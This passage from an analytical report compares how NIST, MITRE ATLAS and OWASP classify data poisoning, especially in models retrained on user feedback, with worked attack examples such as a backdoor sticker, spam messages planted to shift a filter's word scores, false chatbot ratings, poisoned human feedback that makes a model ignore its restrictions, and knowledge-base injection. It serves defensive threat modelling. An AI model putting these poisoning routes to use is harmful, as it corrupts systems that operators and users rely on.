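1. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs. This takes training data control.
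2. The model learns to connect the sticker with speed limits.
3. Someone puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, and the model misreads it. This takes testing data control, which NIST defines as changing samples "at model deployment time".

The stage axis has only "training" for this attack, whereas the two capabilities cover both its beginning and its end. (An attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor without touching the data, particularly if the victim pays someone else to do the training.)

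Once models learn in use, backdoors may not be the only attacks that require control of both training and testing data. The spammer writes both the harmless message and the later advertisement. NIST could answer that controlling testing data means altering a sample, for instance by adding a trigger, and the advertisement needs no alteration. This answer works less well for the industrial attack, in which the attacker falsifies sensor readings both before and after the retraining.

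In a continually retrained system, one channel can give an attacker control of both test data and training data. Anyone who can send an email to the filter controls a test sample today and, if the operator archives the email, a training sample next Sunday. Even query access may be enough to poison the model. The attacker that Hillel and colleagues simulated only sent prompts to a chatbot and rated the answers. NIST connects query access with evasion, privacy attacks and attacks through prompts, but neither of its descriptions of that capability mentions poisoning. To find this threat with NIST's list, an analyst has to ask whether the operator later trains on what users submit.

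### Human feedback, supply chains and retrieved text

For generative AI, NIST divides the training stage into pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of data, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. Poisoning can affect both. NIST specifically includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of answers to steer the model. Developers may collect this data from many people, and one of them could poison it by planting a phrase that makes the model ignore its restrictions.

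It is unclear whether NIST AI 100-2 means comparisons made by hired raters or by users of a released chatbot. The comparisons in its example training pipeline form a small, high-quality set, which sounds more like the work of hired raters than thumbs-up clicks. The report comes closer to continual retraining in its advice on attacks through prompts, where it warns that a safety evaluation may no longer hold after the developer collects more data or improves the model.

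NIST discusses data poisoning of generative models under supply-chain attacks, because developers depend on data that other people produce. In one example, a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, and an attacker buys some of the expired domains on the list and replaces their content. As a defence, the publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and developers can check their downloads against it.

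Comparing hashes works for a dataset with a known original version, but it cannot catch a false rating from a user, because the rating arrives exactly as the user sent it. An operator who trains on feedback and looks under the supply-chain heading will therefore find a check that does not help. NIST also recommends filtering the data, which does apply to feedback, but warns that finding poisoned examples in a large collection may be very difficult.

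The chapter classifies data poisoning by where the data came from, but the document's index classifies it by the harm it does. NIST introduced the index in 2025 to help practitioners refer to attacks precisely and consistently. For generative AI, the index lists data poisoning under availability and integrity, and only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. NIST classifies planting a malicious document in that store as an inference-time attack, a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs "resource control", meaning control of material that the model reads while in use. This classification is sensible because reading a document does not change the model's parameters. However, NIST calls one version of the attack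 "knowledge base poisoning", even though its glossary limits poisoning to the training stage.

The distinction is harder to apply when an operator uses the same documents for both retrieval and training. Suppose a company's support chatbot retrieves posts from a customer forum, and every three months the company fine-tunes the chatbot on the forum's archive. An attacker publishes a post with false repair instructions. The next day the chatbot retrieves the post and repeats the instructions, which in NIST's terms is an inference-time attack through resource control. At the end of the quarter the company fine-tunes the chatbot on the archive, including the post, which is data poisoning through training data control. Deleting the post from the forum stops the chatbot from retrieving it, but doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

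### Is every retraining a new training stage?

The best argument for NIST's label is that retraining is training. When an operator refits a filter on Sunday, the filter learns parameters from data, which is all that the glossary requires. The definition does not say that this happens only once, or only before release. Each update can be written as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_k, D_{k+1}),$$

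where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of version $k$ and $D_{k+1}$ for the data used to produce the next version. (A filter refitted from scratch ignores $\theta_k$.) A message planted in $D_{k+1}$ while version $k$ is in use poisons version $k+1$, and it does so through that version's training. On this reading there is no contradiction in calling Monday part of both deployment and training, because the two words refer to different versions.

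Treating retraining as part of training fits the passage on industrial detectors, and Huang and colleagues also classified periodic retraining this way. This reading is useful in practice because NIST's training-stage defences, such as removing suspicious examples before fitting the model, then apply to every update.

One difficulty is how long the training stage lasts. Suppose the Sunday refit takes two hours. If the training stage is only the time when the model learns its parameters, it lasts 2 of the week's 168 hours, and a message sent on Monday falls outside it. To include Monday, the stage must also cover the collection of $D_{k+1}$. But the operator collects data all week, so the system would then always be in the training stage.

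The label is consistent if a stage means a step in a process rather than a period of time. Tampering with training data then belongs to the training stage whenever the attacker does it, which is close to what Barreno and colleagues meant by influence over training. But under this reading the label no longer indicates when the attack happened, and hazard analysts who read "training" as "before release" rely on it for that.

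Online learning is the extreme case, because $D_{k+1}$ is a single example or a small batch. A detector that updates after each of 10,000 daily requests has 10,000 training stages a day, each followed by a deployment stage of one request. These stage labels are correct, but they do not help an analyst tell one attack from another.

NIST notes that developers usually validate and test a model before they deploy it. If every retraining is a new training stage, every new version should go through those tests before it goes live. This is feasible with weekly retraining, but a detector that updates after every request leaves no time for testing unless the operator holds new data back, as Kloft and Laskov suggested. NIST does not say how often to repeat the tests. Its label is therefore defensible for any one version of a model, but it is useful to an analyst only if they know which version it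 refers to and test each one.

### Changes since the 2023 edition

NIST's 2023 edition, published in January 2024, already had the rule about the training stage and the passage on industrial detectors. It had no section on real-world poisoning, no discussion of poisoned human feedback and no index. It cited a Microsoft report for the claim that poisoning is considered the most critical vulnerability of machine-learning systems in production. The 2025 edition drops that claim and adds the statement that poisoning is difficult to mount. This change matters to anyone who relies on either edition to judge how likely an attack is, but NIST does not explain it.

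The glossary entries changed as well:

| Entry | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | The model "is trained using training data" | The model "learns parameters that minimize its error" |
| Deployment stage | The model "is deployed on new data" | The model is in "a live or real-world environment" |
| Poisoning attacks | Attacks "at training time" | The adversary "interferes with a model during its training stage" |

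The older entries also left unclear which stage a model that learns from new data is in. The newer, more precise wording makes it easier to see that a model can be in both.

When NIST released the March 2025 edition, it said it planned to update the document every year, but its publication page still showed that edition in mid-November 2026. NIST uploaded a corrected file in April 2025, with changes to the author affiliations and figure descriptions. In June 2025 it added a note about an error on page x, where the index begins, and it intends to fix the error in a future version. Anyone citing an attack's identifier from that page should check the note first.

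Another NIST project already uses more stages. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, and divided the life cycle into model training, deployment and maintenance. Controls can also have a fourth label, "continuous". In both of the outline's example systems, the operator updates the model with outcomes from use. One predicts equipment failures and learns from the maintenance that was actually needed. The other screens job applicants and learns from interviews and hires. The second is a clear case of feedback-driven retraining, because the model's output affects who gets an interview and therefore which outcomes it can learn from.

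Each control in the outline has a field for one or more stages and another for the AI 100-2 attacks it addresses. A maintenance-stage control could therefore list an attack that AI 100-2 assigns to training. The outline assigns stages to controls, not to attacks, and leaves the definition of maintenance to a later draft. But an operator who follows it would still have a place to record checks on a model already in use.

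## Where does MITRE ATLAS place poisoning, and what do its tactics say about timing?

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, places the poisoning of training data under Persistence, its heading for techniques that help an attacker keep a foothold. An attacker can have that aim at any point in a model's life. Analysts using ATLAS therefore don't have to assign a planted message to training or deployment, as NIST's stages require, but they also can't tell from the heading when the attack happened.

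### Sorting by the attacker's aim

ATLAS mainly lists techniques, the things an attacker does, and groups them under 16 tactics, the reasons for doing them. Most tactic definitions begin "The adversary is trying to" and then state an aim, such as stealing passwords. Fourteen of the tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

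MITRE lists the tactics in a fixed order, from Reconnaissance to Impact, which roughly follows the course of an intrusion but not a model's life cycle. AI Attack Staging, which includes training a substitute model to practise on, comes thirteenth, seven places after Persistence, although an attacker can do some of that work offline before touching the target. One technique can also appear under several tactics. Evade AI Model is listed under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact, because an attacker might fool a detector to get in, stay hidden or do damage.

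None of these aims depends on whether the model has been released. An attacker could seek persistence in a company's first training run or in a system that has been live for two years.

### The entry for data poisoning

The main entry for data poisoning is AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning. In data release 2026.07, MITRE defines it as manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model in order to influence the model's behaviour. The attacker may add, remove or modify samples, alter labels, or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". This may cause targeted errors, unsafe behaviour, worse performance or a backdoor, and these effects may outlast the attacker's data. MITRE links the entry to one tactic, Persistence.

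The phrase about feedback and data collection suits continually retrained systems well. It covers the false ratings that Hillel and colleagues gave a chatbot, and probably also the false sensor readings that Kravchik and colleagues fed to industrial detectors. The definition does not specify whether training happens before or after release, so it also covers a filter's weekly retraining.

The entry also has a "technique maturity" rating, a field that MITRE added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest level, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Training Data Poisoning has the highest level, Realized, which contrasts with NIST's remark that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world. However, the rating is not evidence that real attackers have poisoned models through feedback.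 It applies to the whole entry, and PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that copies ATLAS entries, already showed it in May 2026, before MITRE added the words about feedback.

### What changed in July 2026

The entry used to have a different name and a narrower definition. In August 2026, the *Poison Training Data* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, still showed the older text. The copy on PromptRiskDB also shows the older tactics.

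| | Earlier entry | Release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
| What the attacker manipulates | Data or its labels | Samples, labels, feedback or data collection |
| Effect | A hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later | Targeted errors, unsafe behaviour, worse performance or a backdoor |
| Routes to the data | Supply-chain compromise, or access to the system | Supply-chain compromise, or access to a training pipeline |
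| Tactics | Persistence and Resource Development | Persistence |

Resource Development covers the things an attacker creates, buys or steals to support an operation.

The change falls between two releases. AICSR's *mitre atlas*, an archived capture of release 2026.05 from 27 May 2026, still lists Poison Training Data. The entry in release 2026.07 has a modification date of 31 July 2026. (The header of that data file still gives 27 May as its own modification date, so it is a poor guide to the age of the contents.)

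A neighbouring entry, MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (formerly AML.T0019), disappeared in the same period. It described an attacker who poisons a dataset and publishes it. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* lists it under Resource Development. Release 2026.07 omits the entry but includes a new technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), that covers the same activity. MITRE created the new technique on 31 July and divided it into datasets, models and tools for AI agents. The part on models closely matches MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* (formerly AML.T0058), which is also missing from the new release.

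The data file gives no reason for these changes, but the new entries suggest that MITRE may have removed Resource Development from AML.T0020 to reduce overlap, not because it had changed its mind about when poisoning happens. Previously, preparing a poisoned dataset for release could fall under either AML.T0019 or AML.T0020, and both had Resource Development as a tactic. Now AML.T0115 covers preparing and publishing the dataset and keeps that tactic, while MITRE describes a victim who trains on the dataset as affected by Training Data Poisoning.

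Since the revision, a risk assessment from spring 2026 that cites only "AML.T0020" points to a broader definition with fewer tactics, so it is safer to cite the release as well. ATLAS changes quickly; it had 26 mitigations in September 2025, according to MITRE, and has 37 in release 2026.07.

### Other entries that involve poisoning

An analyst looking for poisoning in ATLAS will find several entries that could apply to the same attack, under different tactics.

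| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Manipulates the data a model learns from | Persistence |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Changes a model's weights, directly or through training | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Compromises data, software, hardware or models that the victim obtains from others | Initial Access |
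| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Degrades a model's performance with adversarial inputs | Impact |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115) | Publishes poisoned datasets, models or tools | Resource Development |

Poison AI Model is broader than model poisoning in the usual sense. MITRE includes direct changes to the weights (a neural network's main parameters), but also "training the model on poisoned data", which overlaps with AML.T0020. An analyst could separate the two by using AML.T0020 for changes to the data and AML.T0018.000 for changes to the model. A successful attack on the weekly spam filter would then get both codes, six days apart, with injection time and learning time recorded separately. MITRE doesn't draw this distinction, though, and its wording describes the attacker as training the model, whereas the operator does so in the spam example.

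The AI Supply Chain Compromise technique describes how an attacker gains access. Its section on data covers public datasets and private ones, which an attacker can poison by changing the labels from an outside labelling service. Neither case resembles a customer giving misleading feedback.

Erode AI Model Integrity is the hardest to place in time. Its stated aim is to erode confidence in the system "over time", so that the owner wastes money on repairs or goes back to doing the work by hand. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter useless to most people, had much the same effect. But MITRE does not specify whether the inputs fool the model one at a time or change it through retraining. The linked mitigations suggest that they fool it one at a time, because they include screening inputs and combining several models but not cleaning the training data. Someone assessing a detector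 that learns online could reasonably choose this entry and find no advice about its training data.

### Is ordinary use a route to poisoning?

MITRE recognises that attackers can reach a model without breaking in. Its AI Model Access tactic includes using a product that contains AI and having "legitimate access" to a model's inference API, the interface through which programs send it inputs. A third technique, Physical Environment Access, covers attackers who influence a model by altering data where it is collected.

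The link between this access and poisoning is weaker. MITRE's API entry lists gathering information, preparing an attack, and sending data to evade the model or erode its integrity, but not Training Data Poisoning. The entry on using a product mentions only what an attacker might learn from logs or metadata. The entry on physical access covers modified versions of digital attacks and does not mention retraining.

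AML.T0020 gives a similar result. Its last paragraph describes two routes, access to a training pipeline and supply-chain compromise. A person who emails a spam filter's users or rates a chatbot's answers has used neither, unless the inbox or the rating button counts as part of the pipeline. Yet the same entry includes manipulating feedback, which ordinary users give, and one of MITRE's case studies concerns files that someone submitted to a virus-sharing platform. The best reading is that ATLAS includes poisoning by ordinary users but does not describe their route, so an analyst has to piece it together from separate entries.

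For the harmless "watch" message and the campaign that follows it, one reasonable combination is:

| When | What happens | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The spammer writes to an address behind the filter | AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI Model Access |
| Monday | The message enters the archive as legitimate mail | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence |
| Sunday | The operator retrains the filter | None | None |
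| The following week | The advertisement reaches the inbox | Evade AI Model | Defense Evasion |

The Sunday row has no technique because ATLAS catalogues attackers' actions, and the attacker takes none that day. It may be the most important row for a hazard analyst, since Sunday is the operator's last chance to remove the message or reject the new version of the filter before the campaign begins.

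### Life-cycle labels on the mitigations

ATLAS does contain life-cycle phases, but MITRE attaches them to mitigations and not to techniques. NIST's 2026 outline of security controls does the same. There are six phases: Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. A mitigation can have several. Those linked to Training Data Poisoning include:

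| Mitigation | Life-cycle phases |
|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | The first four |
| Sanitize Training Data | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation; Monitoring and Maintenance |
| Validate AI Model | AI Model Evaluation; Monitoring and Maintenance |
| AI Bill of Materials | The first three |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation |
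| AI Red Team | All six |

Half of these mitigations are labelled Monitoring and Maintenance, so an analyst who reads them will see that defending against poisoning continues after release. The clearest instruction is in Sanitize Training Data, which MITRE recommends doing before training "and recurrently for an active learning model". "Active learning" normally means the model helps choose which examples people label, but MITRE probably means a model that keeps learning. Under Validate AI Model, MITRE recommends watching for drift in the training data as a possible sign of poisoning. In the earlier example of a slowly poisoned detector, whether such a check worked depended on which version the operator compared the new model with.

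Data Preparation is the last phase in the labels for Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, which means recording where data came from and how it has changed. But a chatbot's operator needs to know the source of this month's ratings as much as the source of the original dataset. MITRE could count each retraining as having its own data preparation phase, but then the label, like NIST's training stage, would no longer show whether the system is already in use.

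MITRE has mitigations for limiting how many requests each user can make, checking users' identities and logging inputs to a live model. It links all three to the theft of information through a model's interface but none to Training Data Poisoning, although all three could help against poisoning by users. Capping each user's requests can reduce an attacker's share of the data, and that share limits how far Kloft and Laskov's detector can move. Identity checks make it harder to get around the caps with extra accounts, and logs could help the operator find and remove everything a suspicious account contributed.

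Request limits would be less effective against the attack by Hillel and colleagues, which needed only 200 poisoned ratings, and MITRE warns that they may not stop attacks that require few requests. Even so, an analyst who follows only the links from AML.T0020 will find more about protecting stored data than about the people allowed to add to it.

### What "Persistence" adds to "training"

An analyst who sees the label Persistence can infer that shutting out the attacker may not end the attack. MITRE defines the tactic as keeping access despite restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions, and notes that attackers often leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models.

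In a continually retrained system, the operator may have to deal with both. In the spam example, 50 planted messages lowered the score of the word "watch" from 0.80 to about 0.41. Suppose the operator discovers the attack after the refit and that the rest of the archive stays the same:

- Blocking the spammer leaves the score at 0.41.
- Restoring the previous version of the filter brings it back to 0.80, but the next refit on the same archive lowers it to 0.41 again.
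- Deleting the planted messages leaves the score at 0.41 until the next refit.

To fix the problem permanently, the operator has to delete the messages and either refit the filter or restore the older version. The operator can't infer this from the label "training", which describes how the fault got in but not how long it stays.

Persistence fits the spammer's goal less well, however. MITRE defines it in terms of an intruder maintaining a foothold, and the spammer has only sent email. The spammer sent Monday's message to prepare for a later campaign, which sounds more like AI Attack Staging. MITRE includes "poisoning the target model" in its definition of that tactic, but it links only Poison AI Model to it, not Training Data Poisoning.

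Poisoning does not always persist either, as the earlier examples of the weekly detector and the batch-averaging monitor show. How long the effect lasts depends on how the operator updates the model, which ATLAS does not record.

The tactic also doesn't specify when the poisoned data was injected, when the model learned from it or when it took effect. ATLAS would put both an attacker's tampering with a dataset a year before release and a user's false ratings from last week under AML.T0020 and Persistence. Tests before release might have caught the tampered dataset, but they could not have caught the ratings, which came later.

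## Where do the OWASP lists place poisoning through feedback?

OWASP publishes several lists that cover data poisoning, and they classify poisoning through feedback differently. A draft list from 2023 has a separate entry for it, called Model Skewing. The AI Exchange, OWASP's most detailed catalogue of AI threats, classifies it as data poisoning and as a development-time threat, even when the attacker is a customer using the released product.

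The lists also differ in status. The entries in the Machine Learning Security Top 10 are dated 2023, and OWASP labels version 0.3 a draft that changes frequently. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications 3 August 2026. The AI Exchange began in 2022 and covers all kinds of AI. Its contributors revise it continuously instead of publishing fixed editions. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange has been a "flagship" project since March 2025, while top-10 lists are meant more to raise awareness than to cover every threat. The AI Testing Guide is newer, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

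### Data poisoning, model skewing and model poisoning

Three entries in the Machine Learning Security Top 10 could apply to a model that learns from its own use. In ML02, Data Poisoning Attack, the attacker manipulates the training data to make the model behave badly. In ML08, Model Skewing, the attacker manipulates the *distribution* of the training data, according to the Japanese edition, OWASP's *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) says attackers do this by taking advantage of the "MLOps feedback process" (MLOps is the work of running and updating models in live use). ML10, Model Poisoning, is less relevant here because someone who gives false feedback changes the model's parameters only indirectly, when the operator retrains it.

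OWASP scores each entry for one sample scenario:

| | ML02 Data Poisoning | ML08 Model Skewing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3 (moderate) | 5 (easy) |
| Specific to the application | 4 | 4 |
| Specific to operations | 3 | 3 |
| Detectability | 2 (difficult) | 2 (difficult) |
| Technical impact | 4 (moderate) | 5 (difficult) |

The attacker in ML02 already has access to the training data. ML08's higher exploitability score makes sense if giving feedback requires less access than getting into a training database.

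The last row is harder to interpret. A 5 in the impact column ought to mean severe harm, but it is labelled "difficult". Under ML01, an entry on manipulated inputs, OWASP explains the same score by the technical knowledge the attack requires. If the score means the same under ML08, that attack is both easy to exploit and technically difficult. OWASP also cautions that the ML01 chart is only a sample and that the actual risk depends on the system. An analyst should therefore not copy these numbers into a risk matrix.

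### Is model skewing a different attack?

The definitions barely distinguish the two entries, since adding poisoned examples to a training set nearly always changes its distribution. In the spam example, the 50 planted messages manipulated both the training data and its distribution, raising the share of legitimate mail containing "watch" from 1% to almost 6%.

Whether an attack uses feedback doesn't cleanly separate ML02 from ML08 either. Suppose the spammer instead opens 50 webmail accounts, sends one message containing "watch" to each, and marks it as "not spam". This is false feedback, so it belongs under ML08. In the original attack, the messages entered the archive as legitimate mail by default, without any feedback, so it seems to belong under ML02, whose first scenario is about training a spam classifier. Yet both attacks add 50 messages with the same label to the same archive, and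 the score of "watch" falls by the same amount at the same Sunday refit.

ML08 could be read as a different attack, in which the attacker changes the distribution of the training data without adding false records. Suppose a shop uses customers' delivery reports to train a model that chooses couriers. One courier makes 1,000 deliveries and damages 50 parcels. If a tenth of customers send a report, whether or not their parcel was damaged, the shop receives 100 reports, 5 of them about damage. If a rival courier persuades 40 of the 50 customers with damaged parcels to report, while 95 of the others report as before, the damage rate in the data rises from 5% to about 30%, even though every report is true.

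"Manipulating the distribution" describes this attack better than ML02's phrase about injecting malicious data, but ML08's controls are not designed for it. OWASP recommends checking that feedback is authentic, rejecting data in an unexpected format, and removing inaccurate or malicious records. The true reports about damaged parcels would pass all three checks. Anomaly detection, which ML08 also recommends, might flag the sudden rise in complaints.

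ML08 is therefore best understood as data poisoning by a particular route. O'Reilly also counts contamination through a retraining loop as data poisoning and doesn't give it a separate name. The AI Exchange counts it as data poisoning too, and its data-poisoning entry refers to ML02 but not to ML08. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, is also one of the three lead authors of the 2023 list.

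A separate entry is still useful because it draws operators' attention to the feedback loop. ML02's controls mostly protect a stored dataset through encryption, firewalls and access limits. An operator who used only ML02 could secure the training database thoroughly without considering who is allowed to rate the model's answers.

### Can an operator keep training data apart from production data?

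OWASP's controls for ML02 include separating training data from production data, meaning the live system's data, to reduce the risk of compromise. A system that retrains on field data later uses its production data for training, so its operator can apply this control only in part.

The operator can still give the live system and the training archive separate storage and permissions. For instance, the live system could copy its data to the archive once a day but have no permission to change what is already there. Someone who broke into the live server could not then rewrite last year's examples. In Kloft and Laskov's terms, the attacker could no longer "write" to the training data but could still "append" to it, which is all that most of the attacks described earlier require.

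The AI Exchange has a more workable version of this control. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends dividing training data into areas with different access rules, including an "operational environment" for data collected in use. Field data still reaches the model, but it first passes through a separate training area, where the operator can check data arriving from less protected areas.

ML02 also recommends testing the model on a validation set that it has not trained on. This works less well if the validation set comes from the same field data. Suppose the operator of the spam filter holds back a random fifth of the archive, or 410 messages. About 10 of the 50 planted messages will be among them, labelled as legitimate, so the test will count them as correct when the filter lets them through. About 8 of the held-back messages will be real spam containing "watch", but missing all of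 them would lower the filter's accuracy by only about two percentage points. To notice the attack, the operator would need test messages that the spammer could not have supplied, or a separate test for spam about watches.

### Should an operator under attack keep retraining?

OWASP's advice in ML08 for preventing model skewing includes regularly retraining the model on updated and verified data, so that it keeps up with current trends. However, retraining is also how false feedback gets into the model.

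The detector that drifted week by week shows both effects. With an attacker supplying 10% of each batch, its centre could move by at most $0.11r$, where $r$ is the detector's radius. Retraining daily instead of weekly would not change that limit if the attacker still supplied 10% of each batch and each update gave new data the same weight. The centre would approach that limit in days instead of weeks, but it would also recover seven times as fast once the attacker stopped.

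Much therefore depends on the word "verified". If screening removed half of the attacker's points and no legitimate ones, 5 attack points would remain for every 90 legitimate ones, and the limit would fall to

$$\frac{5}{90}\,r \approx 0.056r.$$

In this example, better screening reduces the greatest possible harm, while more frequent retraining only changes how fast the harm arrives and fades.

Some of the verification OWASP suggests would do little against a dishonest user. A digital signature can show which account sent a rating and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the rating is honest. OWASP also advises giving only authorised staff access to the feedback loop, which can work for a factory whose own technicians record repairs but not for a public chatbot that learns from its users' ratings.

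OWASP's six controls for ML08 do not include pausing retraining or returning to an earlier model version. An operator who suspects an attack but can't yet identify the bad data may need to do both, as in Kloft and Laskov's model of a detector that stops learning when false alarms rise. During a long pause, however, the model gradually falls behind real changes. The AI Exchange partly addresses this omission by recommending that operators keep versions of datasets, so that they can trace a problem and restore the earlier data.

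### How the AI Exchange divides threats

The AI Exchange sorts threats into three groups. Development-time threats arise when an organisation obtains and prepares data, or when it trains or acquires a model. Input threats come from people using the model, for example by sending it misleading inputs. The third group covers other attacks on the running system, such as stealing users' inputs.

The OWASP AI Exchange puts data poisoning in its development-time group, but recognises that the attacker may act after release. Its list of ways to poison data includes "manipulating data entry in operation". In its example, someone creates fake accounts and posts positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. This is feedback-driven retraining, because the reviews influence which products people see and buy. The Exchange also warns that if a model trains continuously on data collected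 at runtime, that data needs protection in the live environment.

Poisoning a model through fake reviews fits one of OWASP's descriptions of development-time attacks but not another. The overview defines the group by activity, and collecting reviews for the next version of a model is a way of obtaining data. The attack therefore belongs in the group, for much the same reason that NIST can treat every retraining as training. But the entry for model poisoning "in the broad sense", which includes data poisoning, describes an attacker who manipulates the engineering environment or the supply chain, and a person can post fake reviews without entering either.

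The Exchange's threat matrix follows the second description. These are its rows for attacks on the integrity of a model's behaviour:

| Where the attacker acts | Threats listed |
|---|---|
| Runtime: using the model | Direct and indirect prompt injection; evasion |
| Runtime: breaking into the deployed model | Runtime model poisoning |
| Development: engineering environment | Direct model poisoning; data poisoning |
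| Development: supply chain | Supply-chain model poisoning |

The fake reviewer acts at runtime by using the product, but the matrix lists data poisoning only beside the engineering environment, not in the row for runtime use. An analyst who reads the matrix from left to right, starting with what an outsider can reach, will not find poisoning through feedback.

Elsewhere the overview describes the timing of poisoning well. It notes that some attacks take several steps, as when someone hacks into a training database, plants samples, waits until the data "has been used for training", and then presents inputs that exploit the result. Those steps correspond to injection time, learning time and effect time, but the matrix can record only injection time. The example also starts with a break-in, so it doesn't show that injection can happen in live use.

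### What the label does to threat modelling

The Exchange provides questions to help organisations find the threats that apply to them. For poisoning, the main question is who trains or fine-tunes the model. An organisation that trains or fine-tunes its own model should consider poisoning in its development environment and in data from third parties. This part has no question about whether the model learns from what users submit.

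For retrieval-augmented generation, OWASP asks whether anyone other than trusted engineers can add or influence documents, for instance through support tickets or uploads. The same question would work for the training data in a model's next update.

The overview discusses whether suppliers that host models train them on customers' input, but it treats this as a confidentiality concern. According to the overview, suppliers do not do this in the vast majority of cases. Where a supplier does, customers should also consider whether other customers could poison the model through their input.

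The Exchange lists monitoring use, limiting the number of requests and restricting model access as controls for input attacks. Its list of controls for data poisoning includes none of them, even though the Exchange gives fake accounts as an example of data poisoning. MITRE's links from Training Data Poisoning also omit these controls.

Some of the controls the Exchange lists suit repeated training better than others. One control, adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, did not reliably work in Hillel and colleagues' experiments on chatbot ratings. Data quality control is a better fit. OWASP recommends checking new samples before training, for example with Reject On Negative Impact, a method Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters. It warns that these checks cannot repair a model that has already learned from the data, so a continually retrained system needs them before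 every update. The overview also advises retesting after any change to a model, because even a small change can invalidate earlier evidence.

### "Runtime poisoning" usually means something else

OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* defines the Exchange's entry on direct runtime model poisoning as altering the parameters in the live system or compromising the logic that handles the model's inputs and outputs. Despite its name, the entry does not cover a model poisoned through feedback from its users. The recommended defences include access control, encryption and checksums that reveal changes to a stored file.

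These defences are meant for deployed models that nobody should be changing. In online learning, each update changes the model's checksum, whether or not the data was poisoned. A checksum can still reveal tampering with a saved version between scheduled updates, but it can't show whether the last update used poisoned data.

A second runtime entry, augmentation data manipulation, comes closer to poisoning through feedback. Augmentation data is information that a system adds to a model's input, such as retrieved documents or an AI agent's memory. In OWASP's example, someone sends a customer-support system a request containing an invented returns policy. An agent saves a summary of the request in a shared store, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until somebody finds and deletes the summary.

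OWASP calls this kind of manipulation "very similar to data poisoning", and its development-time entry for data poisoning also includes data used in this way, so the invented policy can fall under either heading. But if the company fine-tuned its model on the support requests, the lasting change to the parameters would fall only under the development-time heading. The Exchange has no runtime category for false information that a model learns from while in use, only for false information that it looks up.

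### The list for language models

OWASP's LLM list has renamed and renumbered its poisoning entry. An earlier edition listed training data poisoning as *LLM03*. The 2025 edition widened the name to Data and Model Poisoning and numbered it LLM04. The 2026 edition numbers it LLM05 and uses LLM04 for Supply Chain, so a risk assessment that cites one of these numbers should also give the year.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* names three stages that an attacker can target: pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, which converts text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. These stages are defined by how data is processed, regardless of whether the system has been released. A company may fine-tune a released chatbot on last month's ratings or embed new documents every day. The entry therefore covers the attack by Hillel and colleagues without calling it a development attack,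 but it doesn't prompt readers to ask whether fine-tuning continues after release.

OWASP advises storing information from users in a vector database, a searchable store of embedded text, so that an operator can change it without retraining the whole model. If a user supplies a false fact, the operator can delete the record. This doesn't remove the threat, since the model may repeat the false fact before it is deleted, and the 2025 list has a separate entry for weaknesses in such databases. The database also can't replace training on ratings, which is meant to change how the model answers in general.

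OWASP also suggests testing a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". This is confusing because federated learning is a way of training a model, not a test, and the AI Exchange warns that it gives poisoners more places to attack.

The 2026 edition keeps the wider name. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, the entry has absorbed "fine-tuning subversion" and dropped one place in the ranking. The drop does not necessarily mean poisoning has become less of a problem, because Excessive Agency, which concerns systems with too much freedom to act, rose from sixth place to third.

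### Tests for poisoning

Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 of the Testing Guide to November 2025 and describes four layers of tests: application, model, data and infrastructure. Three test titles in OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* mention poisoning:

| Test | Layer |
|---|---|
| AITG-MOD-02, Testing for Runtime Model Poisoning | Model |
| AITG-MOD-03, Testing for Poisoned Training Sets | Model |
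| AITG-INF-05, Testing for Fine-tuning Poisoning | Infrastructure |

None of the five test titles in the data layer refers to poisoning. Two of those tests cover harmful content and dataset diversity, which an attacker could affect, but someone who ran only the data tests would miss all three tests whose titles do refer to poisoning.

A chatbot that learns from ratings could call for all three. The ratings form a training set, the company uses them for fine-tuning, and the attacker submits them at runtime. A test plan needs to use the word "runtime" carefully, because the AI Exchange uses almost the same name for tampering with a live model's parameters. A test for such tampering would look for unauthorised changes to the model. To test the feedback route, the tester has to submit false ratings, let the operator's normal update run on a copy of the system, and compare the model's answers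 before and after.

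## How do ENISA's reports tie poisoning to life-cycle stages?

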